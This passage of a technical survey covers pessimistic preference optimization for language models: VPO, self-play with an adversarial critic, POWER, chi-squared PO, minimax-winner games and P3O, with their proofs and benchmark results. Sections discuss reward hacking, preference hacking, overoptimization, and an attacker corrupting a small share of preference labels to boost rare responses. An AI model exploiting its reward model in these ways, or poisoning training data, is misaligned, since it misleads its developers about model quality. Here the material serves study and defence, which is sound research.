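Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reach almost the same loss by starting from the reward model. Their method, VPO, fits a reward to the comparisons while penalizing rewards under which the best policy would have a high regularized value. Between two rewards that fit the data equally well, it therefore chooses the one with the lower optimal value. For online learning they reverse the sign of the penalty, so that the learner tries responses that might be excellent.

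Rewards need a fixed level for this penalty to make sense, so VPO requires them to average zero under a chosen calibration policy. If that policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the highest regularized value under $r$ is

$$\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}=\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The penalty is thus a forward KL divergence added to DPO. Calibrating on the preferred responses instead gives the loss of Liu and colleagues.

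For linear rewards, Cen and colleagues prove that the loss in regularized value shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Linear rewards form a convex class, so the maximum over policies and the minimum over rewards can be swapped. But the bound also grows with the square of the learned policy's distance from the calibration policy, measured in the feature-based norm. Guaranteeing in advance that this distance is small requires data that cover every direction in feature space, so single-policy coverage is not enough.

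In simulations with 10 and 50 responses, VPO consistently lost less than a plug-in method. Cen and colleagues also trained three language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on multiple-choice science questions, pairing each correct answer with each wrong one. They compared VPO with DPO and IPO, tuning all three methods, and report that VPO performed consistently well and avoided overoptimization.

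Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, replace the likelihood set with a family of explicit reward models. Distillation trains the policy until the gaps between responses in its implicit reward match those of a reward model. Among policies that match some member of the family, their pessimistic version chooses the one closest to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in forward KL. By the identity above, the member it matches is the one that allows the smallest gain over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They found that distilling from a family was more robust than DPO when the preference labels were biased. According to Huang and colleagues, the convexity problem affects this method.

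### Playing the game without swapping

The learner can also keep the adversary and play against it repeatedly. In the theoretical algorithm of Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, each round begins with a critic that picks the reward $f_t$ least favourable to the current policy, subject to the usual penalty for fitting the comparisons badly. The policy then moves a small step towards what that reward favours:

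$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid x)\propto\pi_t(a\mid x)\,e^{f_t(x,a)/\tau},$$

where a larger $\tau$ means a smaller step. The output is a policy drawn at random from all the rounds.

This works on the four-response example. If the critic first picks the wrong reward, the policy shifts slightly towards the bad response. The other reward is now the least favourable, so the critic switches to it and the policy shifts back. Over each pair of rounds, the two rare responses gain equally, as if each had a reward of 0.5.

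Solving the update for $f_t$ and substituting the result, as in DPO, removes the critic. Each round then minimizes a DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference, plus a term that lowers the probability of responses freshly sampled from $\pi_t$ and raises that of responses in the dataset. The fresh samples need no labels. Ji and colleagues prove convergence to the optimal policy under single-policy coverage and report competitive results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of general benchmarks.

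Huang and colleagues raise two objections. The method needs roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, so an error of 0.1 takes about 100 rounds of DPO-like training. The proof also assumes that for every policy in the class, another policy in the class differs from it by exactly the log-ratio that represents the reward. This requirement on the network replaces convexity but is no easier to check.

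### POWER and comparisons from other models

The methods so far still keep the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a problem when other models wrote the responses. A response may be common in the dataset and clearly good, but rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The bound of Liu and colleagues is then weak because the comparator's KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is large. Rashidinejad and Tian keep the max-min problem but replace the KL penalty with a weighted entropy bonus, $-\sum_a w(a)\,\pi(a\mid x)\log\pi(a\mid x)$, which rewards spreading probability over many responses without reference to any earlier model.

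They set the weight $w(a)$ to one over the response's length $|a|$. Swapping max and min as before, and imitating the preferred responses, leads to a method they call POWER, which maximizes the average over comparisons of

$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(a_+\mid x)}{|a_+|}-\frac{\log\pi(a_-\mid x)}{|a_-|}+\frac1{|a_+|}-\frac1{|a_-|}\right]\right)+\alpha\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(a_+\mid x)}{|a_+|}.$$

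The guarantee for the max-min policy has the same squared coverage coefficient as before, but it replaces the comparator's KL divergence with the logarithm of the product of vocabulary size and maximum length. For a maximum length of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this logarithm is about 17. Without the length weights, the entropy could be as large as 5,400. Exchanging the maximum and minimum again requires regularity conditions on the reward class.

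Rashidinejad and Tian designed POWER around the two unlucky-label problems from the section on estimation error. They define Type I reward hacking as a rarely compared bad response looking good by chance, and Type II as a rarely compared good response looking bad by chance, so that training makes a good initial model worse. On their Type I problem, POWER returns the best available policy for every $\beta$ once $\alpha$ exceeds about $4.7/(n-4.7)$, which is 0.05 for 100 comparisons. χPO fails on the same problem when $\beta\le1/3$, but its theorem does not apply because the data do not come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

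On the Type II problem, where pessimism cannot help, POWER loses more than 0.2. The proposed remedy, dynamic labels, lets the label of each comparison drift during training towards the value at which it would stop changing the model. For a rarely compared pair, the label reaches that value before the model has changed much, so the model keeps its initial preference. For a frequently compared pair, the model learns the observed preference first. The combined method, POWER-DL, therefore stays close to the initial model where data are scarce, which works well only if the initial model is reliable there.

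The experiments used Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. In the "existing" columns, other models had written the responses. In the "own" columns, the initial model wrote several responses per prompt, and a reward model chose the best and worst. In the "existing" setting, HelpSteer2 supplied about 7,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback about 61,000. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. SimPO, like POWER, divides log-probabilities by length, but has no imitation term.

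| Method | HelpSteer2, existing | HelpSteer2, own | UltraFeedback, existing | UltraFeedback, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with imitation | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

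χPO matched or slightly beat DPO when the responses came from the initial model and did much worse when they did not, which is the pattern its theory would predict. POWER-DL had the highest score in every column. It is harder to say how much of this is due to pessimism. In the first three columns, SimPO achieves most or all of POWER's gain over DPO, which suggests that correcting for length accounts for much of it. Dynamic labels then add between 2 and 4 points in every setting, and they work by holding the model near its starting point on sparse data instead of by assuming the worst about the reward.

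## What the guarantees assume about how people choose

A pessimistic guarantee holds only if the confidence set contains the true reward, and the proof that it does relies on a model of how annotators choose. Most of the theorems share five assumptions:

- One reward function lies behind everybody's choices.
- The chance of each choice is the logistic function of the reward gap.
- Given the responses, the labels are independent of each other.
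- Rewards stay within a known range.
- The class being searched contains the true reward or the optimal policy.

The first two make up the Bradley–Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for it. For any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A must sum to zero. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. If A beats C only 80% of the time, no reward function fits, even though the majority ordering is consistent.

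Independence matters because the confidence widths depend on the number of labels. Suppose 100 raters give 100 labels each, and labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. The 10,000 labels then carry only about as much information as 900 independent ones, and the usual widths are too narrow by a factor of about 3.

Data can also satisfy the Bradley–Terry model even if the preferences don't reflect quality. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the model holds when the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two fixed distributions. The reward is then the logarithm of a response's probability under the preferred distribution divided by its probability under the rejected one. The datasets that pair Qwen3-32B responses with Qwen3-0.6B responses come close to this case, apart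 from any filtering. Their reward measures how much more likely the larger model was than the smaller one to write a given text.

### Why large reward gaps need so many labels

With $n$ labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated reward gap $g$ is about $1/\sqrt{n\,\sigma'(g)}$, where $\sigma'(g)=\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope falls roughly as $e^{-g}$.

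| Reward gap | How often the better response wins | Labels needed for the same precision, relative to a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 14 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 101 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5,500 |

With a reward gap of 4, the better response has a 16% chance of winning all 100 comparisons, and a gap of 10 would fit those labels even better.

If the learner only has to choose between two responses, it can do so without knowing the exact size of a large reward gap between them. The size matters when the learner has to rank two good responses that the data compare only with a bad one. Suppose the good responses are 4 and 5 units better than the bad one, so they beat it 98.2% and 99.3% of the time. Telling the good responses apart at two standard errors takes about 1,700 such comparisons, but only about 20 if annotators compare them directly.

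*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to remove the exponential factor from online learning. Its algorithm periodically replaces the policy that supplies the second response with a better one, so that new responses are compared with strong ones. The number of labels it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range. The exponential factor is therefore avoidable under the Bradley–Terry model when the learner can choose what to compare.

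An offline learner can't choose which responses to compare, but its data may contain responses of intermediate quality. Estimating a gap of 10 through four intermediate responses, spaced 2 units apart, takes about 90 times fewer labels than comparing the two extremes directly. The general theorems also cover data without intermediate responses, so their exponential factors can be much larger than a particular dataset requires.

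### When the policy class is too small

The χPO theorem assumes policy realizability. Huang and colleagues treat this as equivalent to reward realizability, which means that the reward class contains $r^*$. The two are equivalent when the policy class is built from the reward class, but a network whose architecture was chosen separately may be able to represent the optimal policy for some rewards and not for others.

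Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give a condition for the policy class to contain the regularized optimum when rewards are linear and the policies' log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, up to normalization. Their condition is that the class contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and each reward feature is a combination of policy features. The policy weights must also be allowed to grow as $\beta$ shrinks, since the optimum adds $r^*/\beta$ to the log-probabilities of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

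When the reward and policy classes are both adequate, the difference between the two methods' bounds depends on the dimensions of those classes. With $d_R$ reward features, $d_P$ policy features, and $n$ comparisons, the estimation term is about $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for the two-step method and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO, leaving out coverage factors. The best $\beta$ for DPO is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes its term $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the policy has 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO therefore needs 100 times as many comparisons to get the same bound.

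DPO can go wrong even with unlimited data if the policy class is too small. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(A)\propto e^{\theta},\qquad \pi_\theta(B)\propto e^{-\theta},\qquad \pi_\theta(C)\propto1.$$

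Making A likelier relative to C also makes B, the best response, less likely. DPO finds the implicit reward in its class that best fits the labels, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO fits the reward gap between them and moves $\theta$ the wrong way. The table gives the results at $\beta=1$.

| Method and data | Average true reward |
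|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 0.85 |
| DPO, every pair equally common | 1.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and B | 1.20 |
| Two-step method with the same policy class | 1.42 |

The two-step method recovers the true rewards from any of these datasets if there is enough data on the rarer pairs. It then picks the best $\theta$ for those rewards. DPO has no reward model separate from the policy, so it has to compromise between the pairs.

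Gopalan and colleagues conclude that covering every response is not enough for DPO. But DPO does worse than the reference policy here only if more than about 65% of the comparisons are between A and C, assuming the other two pairs are equally common. When $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generates both responses, as most theorems assume, all three pairs are equally common. DPO then improves on the reference policy but does much worse than the two-step method.

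Their remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an adjustable correction to its implicit reward. A penalty steers these corrections towards combinations that would not change the best policy in the class, at least when $\beta$ is large. Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. They did not measure how much of DPO's shortfall came from a limited policy class.

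### Two groups of raters

Pooled labels from raters who disagree can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if each rater follows it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 70% of raters have high incomes and 30% have low incomes, and the two groups have the rewards below. The last column shows the Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited pooled labels, with every pair compared equally often and the lowest reward set to zero.

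| Answer | High-income raters | Low-income raters | Average reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.06 |
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.19 |
| Discusses only the grant | −3 | 4 | −0.9 | 0 |

The pooled raters prefer an answer that leaves out the grant to one that mentions it 51.7% of the time, and they prefer one that mentions it to one that discusses only the grant 81.7% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, they would then prefer leaving it out to discussing only the grant 82.7% of the time, but they do so only 69.3% of the time. The fitted reward is off by 5 percentage points on each of the three observed rates, however many labels there are.

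Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which is their average chance of winning against the alternatives. This holds because, at the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and a higher reward always means more predicted wins. By the same argument, when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generates both responses, the fit ranks each response by its win rate against responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

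The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on a third. If the data contain only the answer that leaves out the grant and the one that mentions it, the answer that leaves it out ranks highest because it wins 51.7% of the time. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also gives the answer that discusses only the grant more than about 12% of the time, and gives the other two equally often, the answer that mentions the grant ranks highest. The fit then ranks it above an answer that beats each of the others head-to-head. This is a known weakness of Borda voting that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also attributes to RLHF.

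Here that result happens to agree with the average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree in general if disagreement affects every response in the same random way. They also prove that no method can always recover the average-reward ranking from comparisons that don't identify the raters. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses.

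Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a dataset in which half the labels were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 3.7% of prompts designed to elicit harm. A model trained on all the labels did so on 25.1%. They also trained a model to predict a distribution of rewards for each response and ranked responses by a very low percentile of that distribution. This reduced the rate to 13.4% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method is pessimistic about disagreement between labels, so its penalty doesn't vanish as labels accumulate.

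### An error that more data does not remove

With unlimited data, the fitted reward converges to $r_\infty$, the reward whose predicted choices are closest to the actual ones in average KL divergence. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this average weights each pair of responses by how often annotators compare it. Let $\varepsilon_\infty^2$ be the mean squared error in $r_\infty$'s estimate of the reward gap between two responses drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

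For linear rewards, the earlier proof of the confidence ellipsoid still works with $r_\infty$ in place of $r^*$, up to constants, because the slope of the expected log-likelihood is zero at the best fit. Pessimism then limits the loss as measured by $r_\infty$. Converting this into true reward adds the error of $r_\infty$ under both policies:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\text{estimation error}+\varepsilon_\infty\left(\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}-1}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{C^{\hat\pi}-1}{2}}\right).$$

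Only the estimation error shrinks with $n$. The bound also depends again on the learned policy's coverage, which pessimism was meant to remove. If $\varepsilon_\infty=0.05$, $C^{\pi^*}=3$ and $C^{\hat\pi}=201$, the part of the bound that does not shrink is 0.55.

The confidence set does not reveal this problem. Suppose the data only compare an answer that mentions the grant with one that leaves it out. The fitted reward is 0.07 higher for leaving it out, but the average reward is 0.5 higher for mentioning it. A typical interval of two standard errors on either side of the fitted gap excludes the correct gap after about 50 comparisons. After about 3,400 it also excludes zero, so even the pessimistic estimate favours the worse answer.

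A chi-squared penalty can restore single-policy coverage because the inequality behind it holds for any source of error. In the numerical example, setting $\beta$ to 0.025 would reduce the remaining bound from 0.55 to 0.10, but choosing that value requires knowing $\varepsilon_\infty$.

Nika and colleagues state a simpler result. If some linear reward is within $\epsilon$ of the truth on every response, the two-step method's bound grows by only $2\epsilon$. That holds if the fitted reward is equally close on every response, but fitting makes it close only on the data. Suppose response M has a feature value of 0.1 and a true reward of 0.05, and response O has 0 for both. With comparisons of only these two, the fitted weight is 0.5. If a third response has a feature value of 1 and a true reward of −0.5, the fitted reward overestimates it by 1, even though a weight of −0.5 would be within 0.1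 of the truth on all three. The third response's feature-based coverage coefficient relative to O is 10, which multiplies the mismatch of 0.1 to give the error of 1.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues offer an alternative term that shrinks with $\beta$. The term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the best policy in the class and the true regularized optimum. It equals the regularized value lost by restricting the policy class, by the identity used for regularized values. It vanishes as $\beta$ falls only if the class contains nearly optimal policies.

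Wills and colleagues prove a comparable limit for predicting labels. Their bound on DPO's excess log loss has separate terms for the network's limited capacity, the finite sample and the violation of Bradley–Terry. More capacity can remove the first term and more data can remove the second, but the third remains. If all choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, no bounded reward model can avoid a loss proportional to this third term. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also proves guarantees with an extra term, which disappears when Bradley–Terry holds and the class contains the true reward. These results concern labels on responses like those in the data, so turning them into guarantees about a policy's value still requires a coverage factor.

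### Noisy and corrupted labels

Random mistakes do less damage. If every label has the same chance $q<1/2$ of being reversed, a win rate of $p$ becomes $q+(1-2q)p$. This preserves the order of the Borda counts, so an unrestricted fit still ranks responses as it would with clean labels. But it compresses large reward gaps more than small ones, which changes the KL-regularized policy. With $q=0.1$, a gap of 4 shrinks to 2.05 and a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.78.

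Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this when $q$ is known. Writing $\ell(a,b)$ for the DPO loss when $a$ is the preferred response, they use

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\ell(a_+,a_-)-q\,\ell(a_-,a_+)}{1-2q}.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random reversals, equals the loss on the clean labels. Dividing by $1-2q$, where $q$ is the probability that a label is reversed, magnifies sampling error, so learning takes more comparisons, as it does when annotators reverse labels for privacy. The method has a proven bound on the resulting policy's loss, and in experiments it had higher win rates than both DPO and a common heuristic that softens the labels. The correction does not fix mistakes that favour a particular kind of response.

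Deliberate corruption is harder to handle because an attacker can concentrate on rare responses. Someone who controls 1% of the dataset can reverse half the labels for a response that appears in 2% of the pairs, making it look as good as its rivals. Collecting more data does not help if the attacker's share stays the same. Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study datasets in which a fixed fraction of pairs may have reversed labels or altered responses. They learn a reward with a confidence set designed for such data, then choose a pessimistic policy over that set. They use different algorithms for different coverage assumptions. To remain valid, the confidence set must include an allowance for corruption that does not shrink as the dataset grows.

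## Pessimism when preferences do not come from a reward

Choices pooled from different people may fit no reward function, as the admissions chatbot example showed. Some theorists therefore drop the reward and model $P^*(a\succ b\mid x)$, the probability that annotators prefer response $a$ to response $b$ for prompt $x$. This general preference model requires only that the probabilities of $a\succ b$ and $b\succ a$ add to one, so it allows cycles. In the following example, each entry is the chance that the response on the left beats the one at the top.

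| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% |

Suppose response A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Every pair is compared equally often, and A wins 60% of its comparisons while B and C each win 45%. A Bradley–Terry fit then ranks A first, but a policy that always gives A loses 60% of the time to one that always gives C.

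A policy that gives A one-third of the time, B one-sixth and C half the time wins exactly half its comparisons against each response, and so against every policy. This makes it a minimax winner, meaning a policy that no other policy beats on average. If two players each choose a policy and annotators judge their responses, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose a minimax winner, because neither can gain by switching alone.

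Let $\ell^*(a,b)=2P^*(a\succ b)-1$, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and write $\ell^*(\pi,\pi')$ for its average when the policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ generate the two responses. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from being unbeaten:

$$\mathrm{DG}(\hat\pi)=\max_\pi\ell^*(\pi,\hat\pi)-\min_\pi\ell^*(\hat\pi,\pi)=2\max_\pi\ell^*(\pi,\hat\pi).$$

The last step uses the symmetry $\ell^*(a,b)=-\ell^*(b,a)$. A minimax winner has a gap of 0, and the policy that always gives A has a gap of 0.4. If a policy has a gap of $g$, its strongest challenger beats it with probability $1/2+g/4$. If preferences do come from a reward, the policy that always gives the response with the highest reward is a minimax winner.

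Preference models may also be more accurate than reward models. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from the same starting models on the same data. On the reasoning part of the RewardBench benchmark, the preference model's accuracy was 80.7% against the reward model's 74.2% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and 94.8% against 87.8% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In the other three categories, the two were within two points of each other. Cyclic preferences need not explain the difference, since the preference model reads both responses together, which may make mistakes in a solution easier to spot.

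### Why the data must cover the challengers

A pessimistic learner can match any comparator that the data cover when preferences come from a reward, but with general preferences it may fail to find a minimax winner even if the data cover one well. To know that a policy is unbeaten, the learner needs to know how that policy fares against every challenger, and it may not be able to infer this from the policy's results against other responses.

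Huang and colleagues prove this with an example that has four responses, A, B, C and D. The reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C or D. The learner is given two preference functions, one of which is true. In both, A, B and C tie, so the functions differ only in how D compares with the other three.

| Comparison | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against D | Tie | D always wins |
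| B against D | D always wins | Tie |
| C against D | C always wins | D always wins |

Always giving A is a minimax winner in World 1, and always giving B is one in World 2. Each policy has a largest density ratio of only 2. But in both worlds the dataset contains only comparisons between A and B, which either is equally likely to win, so the learner can't determine which world it is in, however much data it has.

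Suppose it gives the four responses with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$, $p_C$ and $p_D$. In World 2 the strongest challenger is D, and the gap is $2(p_A+p_C)$. In World 1 challenger C gains $p_D$ and challenger D gains $p_B-p_C$, so the gap is at least their sum, $p_B+p_D-p_C$. The gaps in the two worlds therefore add up to at least $1+p_A$, so every algorithm has an expected gap of at least 1/2 in one of them. The theorem states a weaker bound of 1/8, which holds for every $n$.

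This example could not occur if the preferences came from a reward. A and B tie, so they would have equal rewards, and D would do equally well against both.

### Unilateral coverage

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, had already found this obstacle in games with many steps, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They proposed unilateral coverage, the condition mentioned earlier that the data cover every pair of policies in which one player keeps the equilibrium policy. For preferences, with $\pi^*$ now standing for a minimax winner, the corresponding coefficient is

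$$C_{\text{uni}}=\max_{\pi,x,a,b}\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,\pi^*(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}.$$

If the minimax winner always gives a response with reference probability 1/2, and the rarest response has a reference probability of one in a million, $C_{\text{uni}}$ is 2 million. If the data had to cover every pair of responses, the coefficient would be $10^{12}$. The data must include comparisons between the winner's response and rare responses, but don't need to include comparisons between two rare responses.

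Cui and Du show that a single missing pair can prevent learning. In their example, each player has two actions. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row. The other player tries to minimize this payoff.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The data cover every row-column pair except row 2 with column 1. The equilibrium is row 1 and column 1 if the missing payoff is 0, and row 2 and column 2 if it is 1. Any algorithm has a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of the two games. These payoffs lack the symmetry of preferences, so Huang and colleagues needed a separate construction.

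Pessimism works when unilateral coverage holds. Cui and Du's algorithm subtracts confidence widths from the payoffs for the row player and adds them for the column player, so each player plans with estimates unfavourable to it. For a single decision with $S$ prompts and $A$ responses, the gap shrinks as $\sqrt{C_{\text{uni}}SA^2/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Unilateral coverage is hard to satisfy for text because a challenger may give any string. $C_{\text{uni}}$ is therefore at least as large as the all-policy coefficient, which was about $10^{470}$ for strings of 100 tokens. A useful guarantee has to rely on preferences that generalize between similar responses.

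### A confidence set of preference functions

Ye and colleagues give such a guarantee for a game with KL costs, in which the first player tries to maximize

$$J_\beta(\pi,\pi')=P^*(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and the second tries to minimize it. The costs make the equilibrium unique. If Bradley–Terry held and the payoff were the log-odds of winning instead of the probability, the game would split into two separate problems of KL-regularized reward maximization.

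Their algorithm fits a preference function by maximum likelihood. It keeps every function in the class whose predictions on the dataset's pairs are close enough to the fitted ones, with a total squared difference of at most $\log(N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the size of the class. It then values each policy by its lowest score against any opponent under any function in this set, and picks the policy with the highest value. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

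$$J_\beta(\pi^*,\pi^*)-\min_{\pi'}J_\beta(\hat\pi,\pi')\le4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coefficient $C$ measures how large the error in predicted preferences between $\pi^*$ and a challenger can be relative to the error on the data, in the worst case over challengers and preference functions. If $C=10$ and $\log(N/\delta)=10$, reaching an error of 0.1 requires 320,000 comparisons.

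As with rewards, the learned policy's own error drops out of the proof. This leaves the error for $\pi^*$ against the opponent that does best under the pessimistic estimate. That opponent depends on the data, so a guarantee made before the data are collected has to cover every possible opponent.

Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets meet this condition. They cite an earlier training run in which the average density ratio exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, one of which had generated training data for the other, which implies an average density ratio of at least $10^{198}$. Their coefficient could be much smaller if preferences generalize well, but they concluded that a fixed dataset was unlikely to be enough and turned to collecting new labels. With three rounds of labels from a simulated annotator, a 7-billion-parameter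 model reached a win rate of 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.4% for the best offline method they tried. They did not train a language model with the confidence-set algorithm, so the 9.4% comes from a different method.

### When pessimism favours unseen responses

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows that the confidence-set approach can push a learner towards responses missing from the data. If annotators always prefer response 1 to response 2 and never see response 3, the pessimistic policy without a KL penalty gives response 3 half the time.

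This happens because response 3 is also a possible opponent. If the learner always gives response 1, its win rate is 0 under the least favourable preference function, in which response 3 always beats response 1. Always giving response 3 has the same worst-case win rate, because response 1 could always beat it. Splitting evenly between them guarantees a win rate of 25%, because whichever of the two the opponent plays, the learner matches it half the time and wins half of those comparisons. But if response 1 in fact always beats response 3, a policy that always gives response 1 beats the split policy 75% of the time.

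More unseen responses make the problem worse. With 99 of them, the pessimistic policy spreads its probability evenly over those and response 1, so 99% of the time it gives a response that no annotator has seen. Under a reward, pessimism assigns unseen responses a low value, so the learner avoids them. In a game, pessimism also assumes that they would beat whatever the learner does. A KL penalty limits the problem if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely gives the unseen responses, but it may not help when another model wrote the dataset and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives them often.

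Gupta and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the opponent. Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of plausible preference functions and $\Pi_C$ a set of policies that the data cover. Leaving out KL costs, the learner solves

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\pi'\in\Pi_C}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

For any two policies in $\Pi_C$, the mean squared disagreement between plausible preference functions is at most $C$ times their disagreement on the data. $\Pi_C$ includes every policy whose density ratio to the policy that generated the dataset never exceeds $\sqrt C$. In the example with three responses, the opponent can use only responses 1 and 2, so the learner always gives response 1.

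If any two plausible functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the data, the learned policy satisfies

$$P^*(\hat\pi\succ\pi)\ge\frac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi_C.$$

With $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the policy wins at least 46% of the time against any covered policy. The guarantee does not apply to uncovered policies, so it does not conflict with the impossibility result. In the four-response example, always giving A and always giving B both satisfy the guarantee, since no covered policy beats either one.

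As with plausible rewards, an exact search is infeasible for neural networks, so Gupta and colleagues optimize a bound on the restricted objective with an algorithm called P3O. P3O trains the policy to win under the current preference model, while training the preference model to rate the policy's current responses lower. A simpler version, PRPO, does the same with a reward model.

They trained models for up to 20,000 steps on summarization and on a helpful-assistant task, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash compare the outputs with those of the reference policy. They tuned the competing methods to avoid overoptimization, which meant a strong KL penalty for DPO and REINFORCE. P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates than both on each task, and their win rates did not decline with further training. Nash-EMA, which uses self-play with a preference model but no pessimism, levelled off at a lower win rate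 on summarization. It achieved similar win rates on the assistant task, but with much longer and more idiosyncratic responses.

The results support pessimism more than they support general preferences. PRPO assumes a reward and still outperformed DPO and REINFORCE, so the improvement did not depend on representing cyclic preferences. The win rates came from a single automated judge, and such judges can be biased.

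### Iterative χPO

Huang and colleagues' iterative version of χPO avoids searching over preference functions by fitting a single function $\hat\ell$ with least squares. It then improves the policy over many rounds, starting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each round, a response's reward is its estimated advantage over a response sampled from the current policy. The next policy maximizes this reward minus the mixed chi-squared and KL penalty and a second penalty for moving away from the current policy. Because χPO's link function expresses rewards in terms of policies, the learner can make this update by regression on unlabelled pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The algorithm outputs a policy drawn at random from all the rounds.

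With plenty of unlabelled pairs, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantee is

$$\mathrm{DG}(\hat\pi)\lesssim\min_{C\ge1}\left\{G_C+\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\right\}.$$

$G_C$ is the largest advantage that any challenger has over $\hat\pi$, minus the largest advantage of a challenger whose chi-squared divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at most $C$ on every prompt. The data therefore do not have to cover every challenger. If some policy beats $\hat\pi$, it is enough for a covered policy to beat $\hat\pi$ by nearly as much. With a million comparisons and $C=10$, the second term is 0.01.

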